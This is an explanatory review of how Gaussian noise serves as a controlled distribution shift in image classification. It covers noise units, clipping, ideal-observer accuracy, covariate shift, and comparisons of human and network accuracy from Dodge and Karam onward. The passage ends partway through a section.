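# Gaussian noise as a controlled distribution shift: how image classifiers and people lose accuracy as noise grows

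## What Gaussian noise does to an image and why it gives a graded shift

Gaussian noise is random variation whose values follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Engineers use it as a standard model of the small errors that heat and electronics add to a signal, and the grain in a photograph taken in poor light looks similar. In image recognition research, experimenters add noise of a chosen strength to test photographs so that they differ by a known amount from the photographs a classifier learned from, then measure how much accuracy the classifier loses. People can look at the same noisy pictures, so the method also allows a comparison between human and machine vision.

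### Images, classifiers and distribution shift

A computer represents an image as a list of n numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, its brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, are 32 by 32 pixels, so n is 3,072. Networks that classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, often take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so n is 150,528.

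A classifier is a rule that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the rule in training, when a program adjusts a very large number of internal weights until the network's labels match the ones people gave to the training images. Test accuracy is the share of new images that the classifier labels correctly. Chance level is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is one divided by the number of categories when all are equally common. It is 10% on CIFAR-10, 0.1% on ImageNet, and 6.25% on the 16-category version of ImageNet that researchers often use with human observers, because people would struggle to memorise a thousand category names.

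Test images ordinarily come from the same distribution as the training images, and any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) call the distribution of natural images p and the distribution of corrupted images q. A sample from q is made by randomly corrupting a sample from p. They define a classifier's robustness to the corruption as the probability that it correctly labels a random sample from q.

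*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) describes a test protocol that controls two kinds of shift separately. One changes how often each category appears, and the other adds Gaussian noise to the images. Adding noise is a covariate shift because the images change while the rule linking image to label stays the same. The protocol adds noise to the training images and keeps the test images clean, which reverses the mismatch of training on clean images and testing on noisy ones. Ford and colleagues explicitly assume that the label stays correct under noise, but this assumption must fail once the noise hides the object.

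### The definition, and its units

If x is the original list of pixel values, the noisy image is

x′ = x + σz

where z is a list of n independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ is a single number that sets the size of the disturbance. The full name is additive white Gaussian noise. "Additive" means that the random number goes on top of the pixel's value, and does not multiply it, replace it or move it elsewhere. "White" means that the errors at different pixels have nothing to do with one another, so that one pixel's error gives no clue to its neighbour's. An equivalent statement is that the noise has the same average power at every spatial frequency, from broad patches down to the finest grain. "Gaussian" fixes how the errors spread. At σ = 0.1, about 68% of pixel values move by less than 0.1 and about 95% by less than 0.2. *Evaluation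 of Explanation Methods of AI* (2022) uses this rule backwards: it starts from the largest change in brightness to allow and sets σ to half of that, so that only about 5% of changes exceed the limit.

Papers report noise strength in several units. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so many papers give σ on that scale, while others give the variance, σ². Multiplying by 255 converts σ from a 0-to-1 scale, and squaring σ gives the variance, but these conversions are easy to forget.

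| σ on the 0 to 1 scale | σ on the 0 to 255 scale | variance, 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10.2 | 0.0016 |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.22 | 57 | 0.05 |
| 0.29 | 75 | 0.087 |
| 0.50 | 127.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 255 | 1.00 |

*Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (2022) gives its noise levels as 0.05 to 0.4 times 255, which are σ values of 0.05 to 0.4 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* (2021) describes an image as practically pure noise once σ reaches about 75 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 0.29 on the 0-to-1 scale. *Beyond the Loss Curve* uses pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so halving its σ values converts them to the 0-to-1 scale.

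Sometimes it is impossible to tell whether a reported noise level is a variance or a standard deviation. Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020), in *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, tested networks at a noise "variance" of 0.05, but their description also calls the variance σ and treats it as the standard deviation. The actual standard deviation could therefore be either 0.05 or about 0.22, which differ by a factor of about 4.5.

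### Why experimenters choose it

Gaussian noise is useful mainly because a single number, its standard deviation σ, sets the size of the shift. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tests methods for detecting when incoming images no longer resemble the training images, and uses noise at σ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 as four steps of one shift. It also uses ImageNet-O, a set of natural photographs unlike the training data, but that shift can't be graded in the same way because a photograph is either from the set or not.

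Other kinds of shift can also be graded. *Control+Shift* (2024) uses images from a generator, a program that turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a picture. Classifiers train on pictures from one region of codes and are then tested on pictures from codes progressively further away. Many of them lost much of their accuracy, even though the pictures did not look drastically different as the shift grew. This shift resembles natural variation more than noise does, but it requires generated images, and it is measured as a distance or an angle between codes, which has no plain meaning in the picture. Noise can be added to any existing photograph and is measured in units of brightness.

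The noise is also independent of what the image shows. Images of trucks and birds receive errors from the same distribution, so the errors carry no information about which animal or object is in the image. The same amount of noise can still harm some images more than others. For example, a pale bird against a pale sky will disappear at a lower noise level than a black one.

Generating new noise samples takes very little compute, so an experimenter can average results over many of them. For their plots of accuracy against noise, Ford and colleagues repeated each measurement ten times. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many noisy copies of an image and take the most frequent answer. They used 100,000 copies of each image for their guarantees.

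When independent Gaussian noise is added to an image twice, the variances add. Noise of σ = 0.3 followed by noise of σ = 0.4 has variance 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, which is the same as adding noise of σ = 0.5 once. Adding the same amount of noise twice therefore multiplies σ by √2, about 1.41, and not by 2. The rule also puts noise levels in order of difficulty. An image at σ = 0.5 is statistically equivalent to an image at σ = 0.3 with more noise added, so an observer who made the best possible use of the pixels could never do better at the higher level, because that observer could always add the extra noise to the cleaner image. Real networks and people are not ideal observers, so they may sometimes do better at a higher noise level even though the task itself is no easier.

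The last convenience is that noise of a given σ moves nearly all copies of an image about the same distance from the original. An image with n values is a point in n-dimensional space, and the noise moves that point. The squared error in each value averages σ², so the total is about nσ² and the straight-line distance from the original is about σ√n. For σ = 0.1, Ford and colleagues calculate a typical distance of 0.17 with three values and 5.54 with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. For CIFAR-10 the spread around 5.54 is only about 0.07, so practically all noisy copies lie in a thin shell around the original, with almost none near the centre.

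A distance of 5.54 is large. Cohen and colleagues point out that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or a hundred values by 25 steps each. They also conclude that natural and noisy images hardly overlap as distributions once σ is moderately high. A network trained only on clean photographs has therefore had no examples from the region where the noisy ones lie, and ordinary training does not require it to label them correctly.

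### What averaging recovers

A noisy image can be far from the original in pixel space and still be recognisable, because white noise largely cancels when neighbouring pixels are averaged. Suppose a picture has two flat grey areas, with brightness 0.45 and 0.55, and the noise has σ = 0.2. The difference between the areas is 0.1, half of σ. Someone who guessed which area a single pixel came from by checking whether it was darker or lighter than 0.5 would be right only about 60% of the time.

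Averaging a block of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the noise. The 16 errors are independent, so their sum has variance 16σ². Dividing the sum by 16 divides the variance by 256, so the mean has variance σ²/16 and standard deviation σ/4, or 0.05. The two areas still differ by 0.1, which is now twice the standard deviation, so the same guess is right about 84% of the time, and more often with larger blocks.

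Averaging over a block blurs away anything much smaller than the block along with the noise, so broad shapes survive but fine texture and thin lines do not. Shrinking a picture has much the same effect, as does pooling, a step inside many networks that replaces a small block of values with their average. How much accuracy an observer loses at a given σ therefore depends on whether the observer can use the large shapes.

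### Resolution, clipping and contrast

The same σ therefore hides more of an image at low resolution than at high resolution. Cohen and colleagues show one photograph of a bird at two sizes, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is hidden at 56 by 56 pixels but still visible at 224 by 224. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of the larger picture reduces it to 56 by 56 and cuts its noise from 0.5 to 0.125, so the larger noisy picture contains everything that a small picture with a quarter of the noise would contain.

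*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reduced CIFAR-10 images to lower resolutions, added noise, and trained a separate network for each combination of size and σ. It then tested whether, for the median test image, the correct label could be shown to win a majority among noisy copies. The networks failed this test from σ = 0.25 at 8 by 8 pixels, from σ = 0.5 at 16 by 16, and only at σ = 1 at the full 32 by 32. The σ at which they failed doubled each time the side length doubled, as expected from averaging, although the agreement is coarse because the noise levels were a factor of two apart.

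Clipping causes a different problem. A screen cannot show a pixel darker than black or brighter than white, so software usually sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This affects almost no mid-grey pixels at σ = 0.1, about a third at σ = 0.5 and about 60% at σ = 1. Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2022) note in *SATBench*, a comparison of people and networks on timed object recognition, that large clipped noise effectively becomes salt-and-pepper noise, a scatter of pure black and pure white dots.

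Clipping affects black and white pixels even when the noise is weak. Half of the errors at a white pixel would push it above 1, and clipping removes these, so the remaining errors only darken it. A white area under noise of σ = 0.5 has a mean brightness of about 0.8 after clipping, and averaging cannot recover the missing 0.2. The noise now depends on the content of the image, so variances no longer add exactly and the distance is no longer exactly σ√n. The handwritten digits of MNIST, another standard test set, are an extreme case, because most of each image is pure black. Cavey and colleagues clipped their noise, and their MNIST network lost far more accuracy than their CIFAR-10 network. They attributed this difference to the uniform backgrounds of the digits. Clipping may have added to it, since on a black background it leaves only errors that brighten the pixels.

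A network can accept brightness values outside the range from 0 to 1, so an experiment with networks alone can leave the noise unclipped. Images shown to people must stay within that range because a screen can't display anything outside it. *SATBench* makes room for the noise by first converting each photograph to greyscale and reducing its contrast to 20% of the original. If the reduction is centred on mid-grey, brightness then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with a margin of 0.4 on either side. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) used the same reduction with noise of up to σ = 0.16, but this noise was filtered into narrow frequency bands and so was not white. According to the supplement, clipping at the strongest setting still affected 20 pixels in two of the images, out of roughly 50,000 pixels in each.

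Reducing contrast makes room for the noise but also weakens the signal, which changes what σ means. At 20% contrast, every brightness difference in the image is a fifth of its original size, so noise with σ = 0.04 is as large relative to the image as σ = 0.2 would be at full contrast. In *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, the journal version of *SATBench*, Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025) describe 0.04 as a small amount of noise, which is true in brightness units but less so relative to the reduced-contrast image.

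Low contrast is itself a mild distribution shift. It had no significant effect on people's accuracy in the *SATBench* check. Of the 88 networks available for the 2023 experiment, however, 12 scored below 50% on the low-contrast grey pictures before any noise was added, and were excluded. The accuracy of the other 76 changed very little.

Converting images to greyscale also removes an ambiguity about how the noise is added. In a colour image, the experimenter can add the same random number to a pixel's red, green and blue values, which produces grey grain, or an independent number to each, which produces coloured speckle. With independent numbers, the noise in the average of the three channels has a standard deviation of only about 58% of σ, so noise with σ = 0.2 can be weaker in colour than in grey.

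### The usual shape of the accuracy curve

As σ increases, accuracy usually follows a falling S-curve. It stays nearly flat while the noise is weak and changes few answers, then falls, often steeply, and levels off near chance. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes the first two stages, reporting that deep networks are relatively robust to small random noise but change their decisions under larger noise, even when the meaning of the picture survives. Accuracy levels off near chance because, once the noise has removed all information about the object, no strategy beats guessing on a test set with equally common categories.

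The noise level at which accuracy falls varies a great deal. At the level that Cavey and colleagues label 0.05, their CIFAR-10 network had dropped from 87% to about 63%, and their MNIST network from 97% to about 18%, where guessing would give 10%. Training on noisy images moves the fall to much higher noise levels. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on noise of the same σ as in the test and had each one classify an image by majority vote over many noisy copies of it. Accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and still 44% at σ = 1, where guessing would give 0.1%.

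To compare accuracy curves, researchers often reduce each one to a noise threshold, the σ at which accuracy crosses a fixed value, usually 50%. The threshold depends on the task as well as the observer. An accuracy of 50% is eight times chance with 16 categories and 500 times chance with 1,000, so a network that looks fragile on the full ImageNet task may look much more robust when it only has to distinguish broad categories, such as birds and trucks.

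## When noise keeps the label and how that differs from changing the content

When a classifier's answer to a noisy photograph differs from the original label, the answer is a mistake only if that label is still right. Some changes to an image make its label wrong. Researchers sort changes to images using two probability distributions, P(X), how often each image X occurs, and P(Y|X), the probability of each label Y for a given image X.

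### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) both define covariate shift as a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) held fixed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the typical example of a system that has to work at night. The categories are familiar, but the images are darker, so the system will probably make more mistakes.

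Semantic shift has several definitions. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term for the appearance of classes that were absent from the training data. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* defines it as a change in P(Y), the label frequencies, which would also cover a test set with the same classes in different proportions. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* defines it as a change in the relationship between image and label, often called concept shift. For example, if labelers decided to count wolves as dogs, the correct label for every wolf photograph would change even though the photographs stayed the same.

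*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) models the distinction with two sets of features. An image depends on semantic features s and covariate features c, but its label depends only on s. The list of labels determines which features belong to c. For example, snow is background when the task is to name animals, but it is a label in ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories.

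Researchers also disagree about whether covariate shift makes an image out-of-distribution. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that tests of detection methods either exclude covariate-shifted images or count them as out-of-distribution. They argue that a good detector should flag new classes and tolerate covariate shift.

### Five changes to a photograph of a dog

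Suppose a classifier's labels include dog, wolf and cherry, and it correctly labels a photograph of a dog. The table lists five ways a test image could differ from that photograph.

| Test image | Kind of change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same photograph with Gaussian noise | covariate | dog, as long as enough of the dog survives |
| A sketch of the dog | covariate, but also a content change | dog |
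| The dog with a pile of cherries pasted in | content change | dog and cherries are both defensible |
| A wolf in the dog's place | content change, to another known class | wolf |
| An animal for which the classifier has no label | semantic, a new class | none of the available labels |

Covariate shift and content change overlap in the sketch. It replaces the colour and texture of the fur with lines, which changes what the image shows, but the animal is still a dog. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 such renditions, including paintings, toys and embroidery, for 200 ImageNet categories. The original ImageNet instructions had asked for photographs only. ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs in these categories and 63.9% of the renditions.

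The pasted cherries make the correct label ambiguous. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point to a real ImageNet photograph that prominently features both a dog and a pile of cherries and so has no unique label. The answer "cherries" does not show that a classifier failed to detect the dog.

After a content change, a person usually has to look at the new image and label it. Kindermans and Staats avoided this by building a dataset that a program can label. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. The program draws the curve from a list of numbers and works out the true label from the curve's coordinates, so it can change the numbers, redraw the curve and label it again. Larger changes flipped the true label more often. Experiments with noise skip relabeling because every noisy copy keeps its source image's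 label.

### How noise changes P(Y|X)

A noisy image keeps the label of the original photograph by definition. If the photograph was of a dog, "dog" remains the recorded answer even at a noise level where nobody could tell. As σ grows, the pixels provide less evidence for that answer.

Suppose every image is a single pixel, with brightness 0.4 in class A and 0.6 in class B, and the two classes are equally common. Without noise, a pixel of 0.6 is certainly from class B. With noise of σ = 0.1, it could also be from class A, with +0.2 of noise added. Comparing the heights of the two classes' bell curves at 0.6 gives a probability of 88% for class B. This falls to 62% at σ = 0.2 and 50.5% at σ = 1.

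The pixel value is the same in all four cases, but the probability of the label is different. Strictly, then, adding noise breaks the rule that P(Y|X) stays fixed. For a noisy image x′ and possible source images x, the general formula is

P(Y|x′) = Σ P(Y|x) P(x|x′)

where the sum runs over all the source images that x′ might have come from. At low noise, nearly all the weight falls on sources of one category, and the label is practically as certain as before. As σ grows, the weight spreads over more and more sources until P(Y|x′) is simply the frequency of each category. Calling noise a covariate shift is thus a good approximation up to some noise level, and the difficulty is to find out where that level lies.

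### The best possible observer for two known images

The effect of noise can be calculated exactly for an observer who knows two images in advance, receives one of them with noise added, and has to say which it was. The two images are equally likely and lie a distance D apart in pixel space. Since small errors are more probable than large ones, the best strategy is to choose the image closer to the noisy one.

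Only the part of the noise that points along the line between the two images can cause a mistake. White Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this part is a single normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The observer errs when it carries the image more than halfway, a distance of D/2, towards the wrong one. The best possible accuracy is therefore

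Φ(D/2σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. For the two grey areas in the earlier averaging example, D is 0.1 for one pixel and 0.4 for a block of 16, and the formula gives the same 60% and 84%.

Two grey images of 224 by 224 pixels that differ by 0.2 at every pixel are a distance D = 0.2 × √50,176 = 0.2 × 224 = 44.8 apart. At σ = 0.5 the accuracy is Φ(44.8), which is practically 100%. The noise moves the image a distance of about 112, two and a half times the distance between the two candidates, but almost all of that movement is perpendicular to the line between them, so it doesn't affect which one is closer.

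Accuracy is 98.7% at σ = 10 and about 87% at σ = 20, where the noise typically shifts a pixel by twenty times the range from black to white. These figures assume unclipped pixel values. Clipping at σ = 20 would turn about 98% of the pixels pure black or pure white. Slightly more pixels would turn white where the original was brighter, so the best accuracy would only fall to about 82%.

### Why naming an unseen photograph is harder

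No experiment on object recognition uses noise anywhere near σ = 20, but weaker noise could still threaten the label, because naming the category of a new photograph is much harder than the task in the two-image calculation.

Accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows. At σ = 20, the best possible accuracy is 87% with two known images that are 44.8 apart, but about 6% with 1,000 known images that are each 44.8 from every other. The noise usually moves the picture closer to one of the 999 wrong images than to the right one. Someone looking at a new photograph has no list of candidates. The dog could be any breed, in any pose, at any size and in any light, so the observer has to weigh all possible pictures of dogs against all possible pictures of wolves.

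The differences that decide the category are also much smaller than a difference of 0.2 at every pixel. Suppose a dog and a wolf in the same pose differ only around the head, by 0.1 over a patch of 20 by 20 pixels. D is 0.1 × √400 = 2, and the best possible accuracy is 98% at σ = 0.5, 84% at σ = 1 and 69% at σ = 2. To reach even these accuracies, the observer must know exactly what both animals look like and where the patch is.

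Nobody can do the same calculation for real photographs, because it would require the probability of every possible picture of a dog. Researchers instead look for the noise level at which people fail, which a later section gives for Gaussian noise, or train a network further on noisy images to see whether its accuracy recovers. A recovery proves that the noisy images still contained information about the label, but people and networks can fail even when that information remains.

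### Measuring severity by the drop in human accuracy

Noise can also be compared with other distortions by how much each lowers human accuracy. A noise level and a blur radius have no common unit, but both make people less accurate at classifying images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used this drop in accuracy as a common scale, with data from an existing collection of laboratory experiments in which people sorted distorted images into 16 categories. The analysis covered 14 sets of images and 65 conditions, each a particular distortion at a particular strength, with four participants per condition.

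Xu and colleagues first convert each accuracy a into a logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Their severity score, a statistic known as Glass's Δ, is

Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / standard deviation without

The logits of the 28 accuracies on undistorted images had a mean of 2.14 (about 89% accuracy) and a standard deviation of 0.28. A condition in which people average 70% has a logit of 0.85 and a score of about −4.6. The score is about −7.6 at 50% accuracy and about −17 at the chance level of 6.25%.

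Human accuracy differed significantly from the undistorted baseline in 58 of the 65 conditions and was significantly above chance in 54. A statistical model that groups similar scores divided the conditions into four regimes: reference, near, far and extreme. In the near regime, people lost a moderate amount of accuracy. The extreme regime contains exactly the conditions in which people performed at chance. The far regime is less clearly defined, probably because few conditions fell in that range.

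The noise in these data is uniform, meaning every error within a fixed range is equally likely, so the results do not carry over directly to Gaussian noise. People performed at chance at the highest noise level, 0.90, but above chance at 0.60. Their accuracy was significantly below the baseline even at level 0.00, which has no noise, so something else about those images or that experiment must have made the task harder.

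Xu and colleagues then asked whether people make the same mistakes. Error consistency measures how much two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what chance would produce given their accuracies. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance. If the actual figure is 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Misclassification agreement measures how often two observers gave the same wrong answer on the images they both got wrong, again corrected for chance.

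In the near regime, people agreed about equally well under all distortions and often gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that mild distortion makes certain images misleading for everybody. Agreement fell in the far regime, where identical wrong answers became rare sooner than failures on the same images, and was lowest in the extreme regime. Two of the paper's analyses of uniform noise are hard to reconcile. One reports a sharp drop in error consistency in the far regime, while the other, based on one noise level per regime, reports only a slight change.

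People's errors depended more on the severity of a distortion than on its type. Patterns of confusion between categories were more similar for two conditions in the same severity regime than for two in different regimes (an effect size of 0.60). Sharing a distortion type had a smaller effect (0.16).

Xu and colleagues compared people with 31 models from three families. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels through small local filters, vision transformers split the image into patches and relate all of them to one another, and vision-language models learn from images paired with text. To score each model, Xu and colleagues divided its agreement with people by the agreement among people in the same condition. In the near regime, vision-language models and convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did. In the far regime, vision-language models and vision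 transformers were about equal, and both agreed with people more than convolutional networks did. Convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under uniform noise. No model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with one another.

These rankings do not isolate the effect of a network's design, because the model families also learned from different data. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained on the standard ImageNet, and the vision-language models on other collections. Xu and colleagues leave open whether training explains part of the difference. They also describe the extreme images as lacking the information needed for recognition, but the data cannot establish that. Four people performed at chance on these images, so the recorded label is no longer a fair standard for people, but a machine might still extract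 some information from the pixels.

### Whether robustness to noise predicts robustness to natural shifts

Even where noise clearly keeps the label, it may be a poor guide to the shifts that occur when classifiers are used. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made the main case for this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings and compared synthetic shifts, which alter existing images, with natural shifts, which use unaltered photographs from new sources. One natural shift is ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. People do about equally well on both test sets, but models are less accurate on the new one.

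A more accurate model tends to do better on every test set, so Taori and colleagues separate robustness from general accuracy. From standard models they estimate the accuracy β(x) to expect on the shifted images when accuracy on ordinary images is x. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds this expectation:

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

They then found that effective robustness to synthetic shifts mostly did not predict effective robustness to ImageNetV2, a natural shift. The correlation with average performance on image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog was r = 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to fool the network, the correlation was −0.05.

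The paper's appendix also reports results for Gaussian noise separately. The ranges below cover two versions of the noisy images, one generated during the test and one read from compressed files.

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to Gaussian noise |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.01 to 0.08 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and surroundings) | −0.13 to 0.00 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | −0.04 to 0.07 |
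| Single video frames, two sets | 0.34 to 0.41 |
| Worst result among neighbouring video frames, two sets | 0.51 to 0.71 |

Robustness to noise was thus almost unrelated to robustness to new photographs, but fairly strongly related to consistent answers across nearly identical video frames. This makes sense because neighbouring frames, like noisy copies, differ in small ways that do not change the content. However, adversarially trained networks were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on one of the video sets than the same networks without adversarial training, even though they beat expectations there by an average of 6.7 points.

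Taori and colleagues provide the most direct test, using ResNet-50 networks trained on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for randomized smoothing, the majority-vote method of Cohen and colleagues. The networks' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was close to zero, at 0.28, 0.04 and 0.12 percentage points. Their accuracy on ordinary images was 70%, 64% and 53%, against 76% for a standard ResNet-50. Training on much larger datasets was the only method that helped across several natural shifts, and its gains were small and inconsistent.

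In a reply to an early version of this work, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with two methods that distort the training images in varied ways, and its error on their renditions fell from 63.9% to 53.2%. Training with speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor, lowered that error only to 62.1%. They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C, a set of 15 synthetic corruptions that includes Gaussian noise, helped on these as well. When they trained on North American shopfronts and tested on French ones, the error rate roughly doubled, and none of the methods helped much.

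Taori and colleagues also tested the renditions in the final version of their paper. Robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness to renditions across all non-standard models (0.35), but more strongly among models with a robustness method other than adversarial training (0.76).

It also depends on the choice of corruptions and the measure of robustness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six groups by whether training on one improved robustness to another. Robustness to two corruptions correlated at 0.67 on average within a group and at 0.10 across groups. Gaussian noise belongs to a group of fine-grained artefacts, so a test made up only of noise gives little information about robustness to changes of colour or position. Robustness to sets of corruptions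 drawn equally from all six groups had an average correlation of 0.75 with robustness to five natural shifts, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for two existing benchmarks.

The two existing benchmarks did better on ImageNetV2, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.92, far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. But Laugros and colleagues measured robustness to natural shifts as the plain drop in accuracy, over 21 models, without first subtracting what ordinary accuracy predicts. The correlations may therefore be high partly because better models do better on everything.

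Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that recent training methods lost much of their benefit on corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), however, in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, found a correlation of 0.76 between average performance on 15 synthetic corruptions and performance on real driving scenes in bad weather or at night. For individual corruptions, the correlation ranged from 0.87 for synthetic against real snow to 0.27 for synthetic brightness against real night. The study tested models that label every pixel of a street scene and did not correct for their performance on clear images.

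Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that accuracy on ordinary images often predicts accuracy on shifted ones almost perfectly. For CIFAR-10 models under synthetic fog, a straight line on suitably scaled axes accounted for 99% of the variation. White Gaussian noise was the most notable exception to this pattern.

In their theory, this happens because white noise lacks the similarity between neighbouring pixels that photographs have. When Miller and colleagues used Gaussian noise with the same correlations between pixels as the CIFAR-10 images, the relationship became stronger. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found the same pattern in how often pairs of networks give the same answer. Two networks with equal accuracy on clean photographs can therefore differ widely under white noise, so the difference has to be measured directly.

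## The first comparisons under Gaussian noise: Dodge and Karam, 2016 to 2019

Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam of Arizona State University made the first direct comparison of people and deep networks on photographs with Gaussian noise. They published four papers on the subject in 2016 and 2017, and a journal article, *Human and DNN Classification Performance on Images With Quality Distortions*, in 2019. The networks in the 2016 and 2017 papers date from 2012 to 2015, and later networks do much better. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* describes improved robustness to noise in recent foundation models, which are large models trained on large amounts of data.

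### Four networks in 2016

The first study in the series, *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016), had no human participants. It tested four networks trained on ImageNet: the Caffe Reference Model (a version of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition), VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16 and GoogleNet. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of the 1,000 categories, and made copies with noise, blur, reduced contrast and two kinds of file compression. The noise had ten levels, from σ = 0.04 to σ = 0.39 (10 to 100 on the 0-to-255 scale).

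Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, and at σ = 0.35 the four networks averaged less than 20%. VGG-16 and GoogleNet lost accuracy more slowly than the other two. Both have many more layers, and the paper suggests that the extra layers helped them learn features that noise does not affect. Four networks are too few to establish this, since they also differ in other ways, including filter size and number of parameters (from 7 million to 138 million).

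Even weak noise could change a network's label. In one example, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a Persian cat, but called it a chow-chow, a breed of dog, after noise with a variance of 50 on the 0-to-255 scale was added. If 50 really is the variance, σ was about 0.03, below the weakest level in the main experiment.

Dodge and Karam also looked at the responses inside VGG-16 for the cat photograph. Noise activated many of the first-layer filters, which respond to fine detail. The responses in the last convolutional layer no longer looked noisy, but they were very different from those for the clean photograph. Blur barely changed the responses in the first layer but also caused large changes in the last. The networks were much more robust to compression and low contrast.

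According to the paper, people could still easily recognise the photographs at σ = 0.35, but this was its authors' own impression, as they had not yet tested anyone. It probably helped that the noise was added independently to the three colour channels, because averaging the channels reduces its standard deviation to about 0.20.

### Training on noisy images

Most people have seen grainy pictures before, so a network that has seen only clean photographs is at a disadvantage. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) therefore fine-tuned VGG-16, which means they continued training the existing network on new images. Half of the training images were clean, and the other half had either noise with a random σ between 0 and 0.39 or blur of random strength.

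The table gives results for two collections of object photographs, Caltech101 (about 100 categories) and Caltech256 (about 250). Each score is the area under the accuracy curve, which can be read as the average accuracy over the range of noise or blur.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Caltech101, noise | Caltech101, blur | Caltech256, noise | Caltech256, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
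| Clean and noisy | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Clean and blurred | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Clean, noisy and blurred | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Training on noise raised the score under noise by about 0.2 on both collections but did little or nothing for blur, and training on blur did little for noise. A network trained on both distortions did fairly well on both, though on Caltech256 it scored slightly lower on each than the network trained only on that distortion. The best results came from combining three networks, trained separately on clean, noisy and blurred images. A small additional network weighted their outputs according to the image, which brought the Caltech256 scores to 0.57 and 0.41.

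Fine-tuning also appeared to switch off some units in the network. Dodge and Karam searched for the image that most strongly activated each of several units in a late layer. For some units, the search found an activating image in the clean-trained network but none after fine-tuning.

### People and networks on ten dog breeds

Later in 2017, Dodge and Karam published the first comparison with people, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*. They wanted to know whether networks lose accuracy under noise because the noise destroys the information needed to name the object, or because the networks fail to use information that is still there. If people can name the object, the information must have survived.

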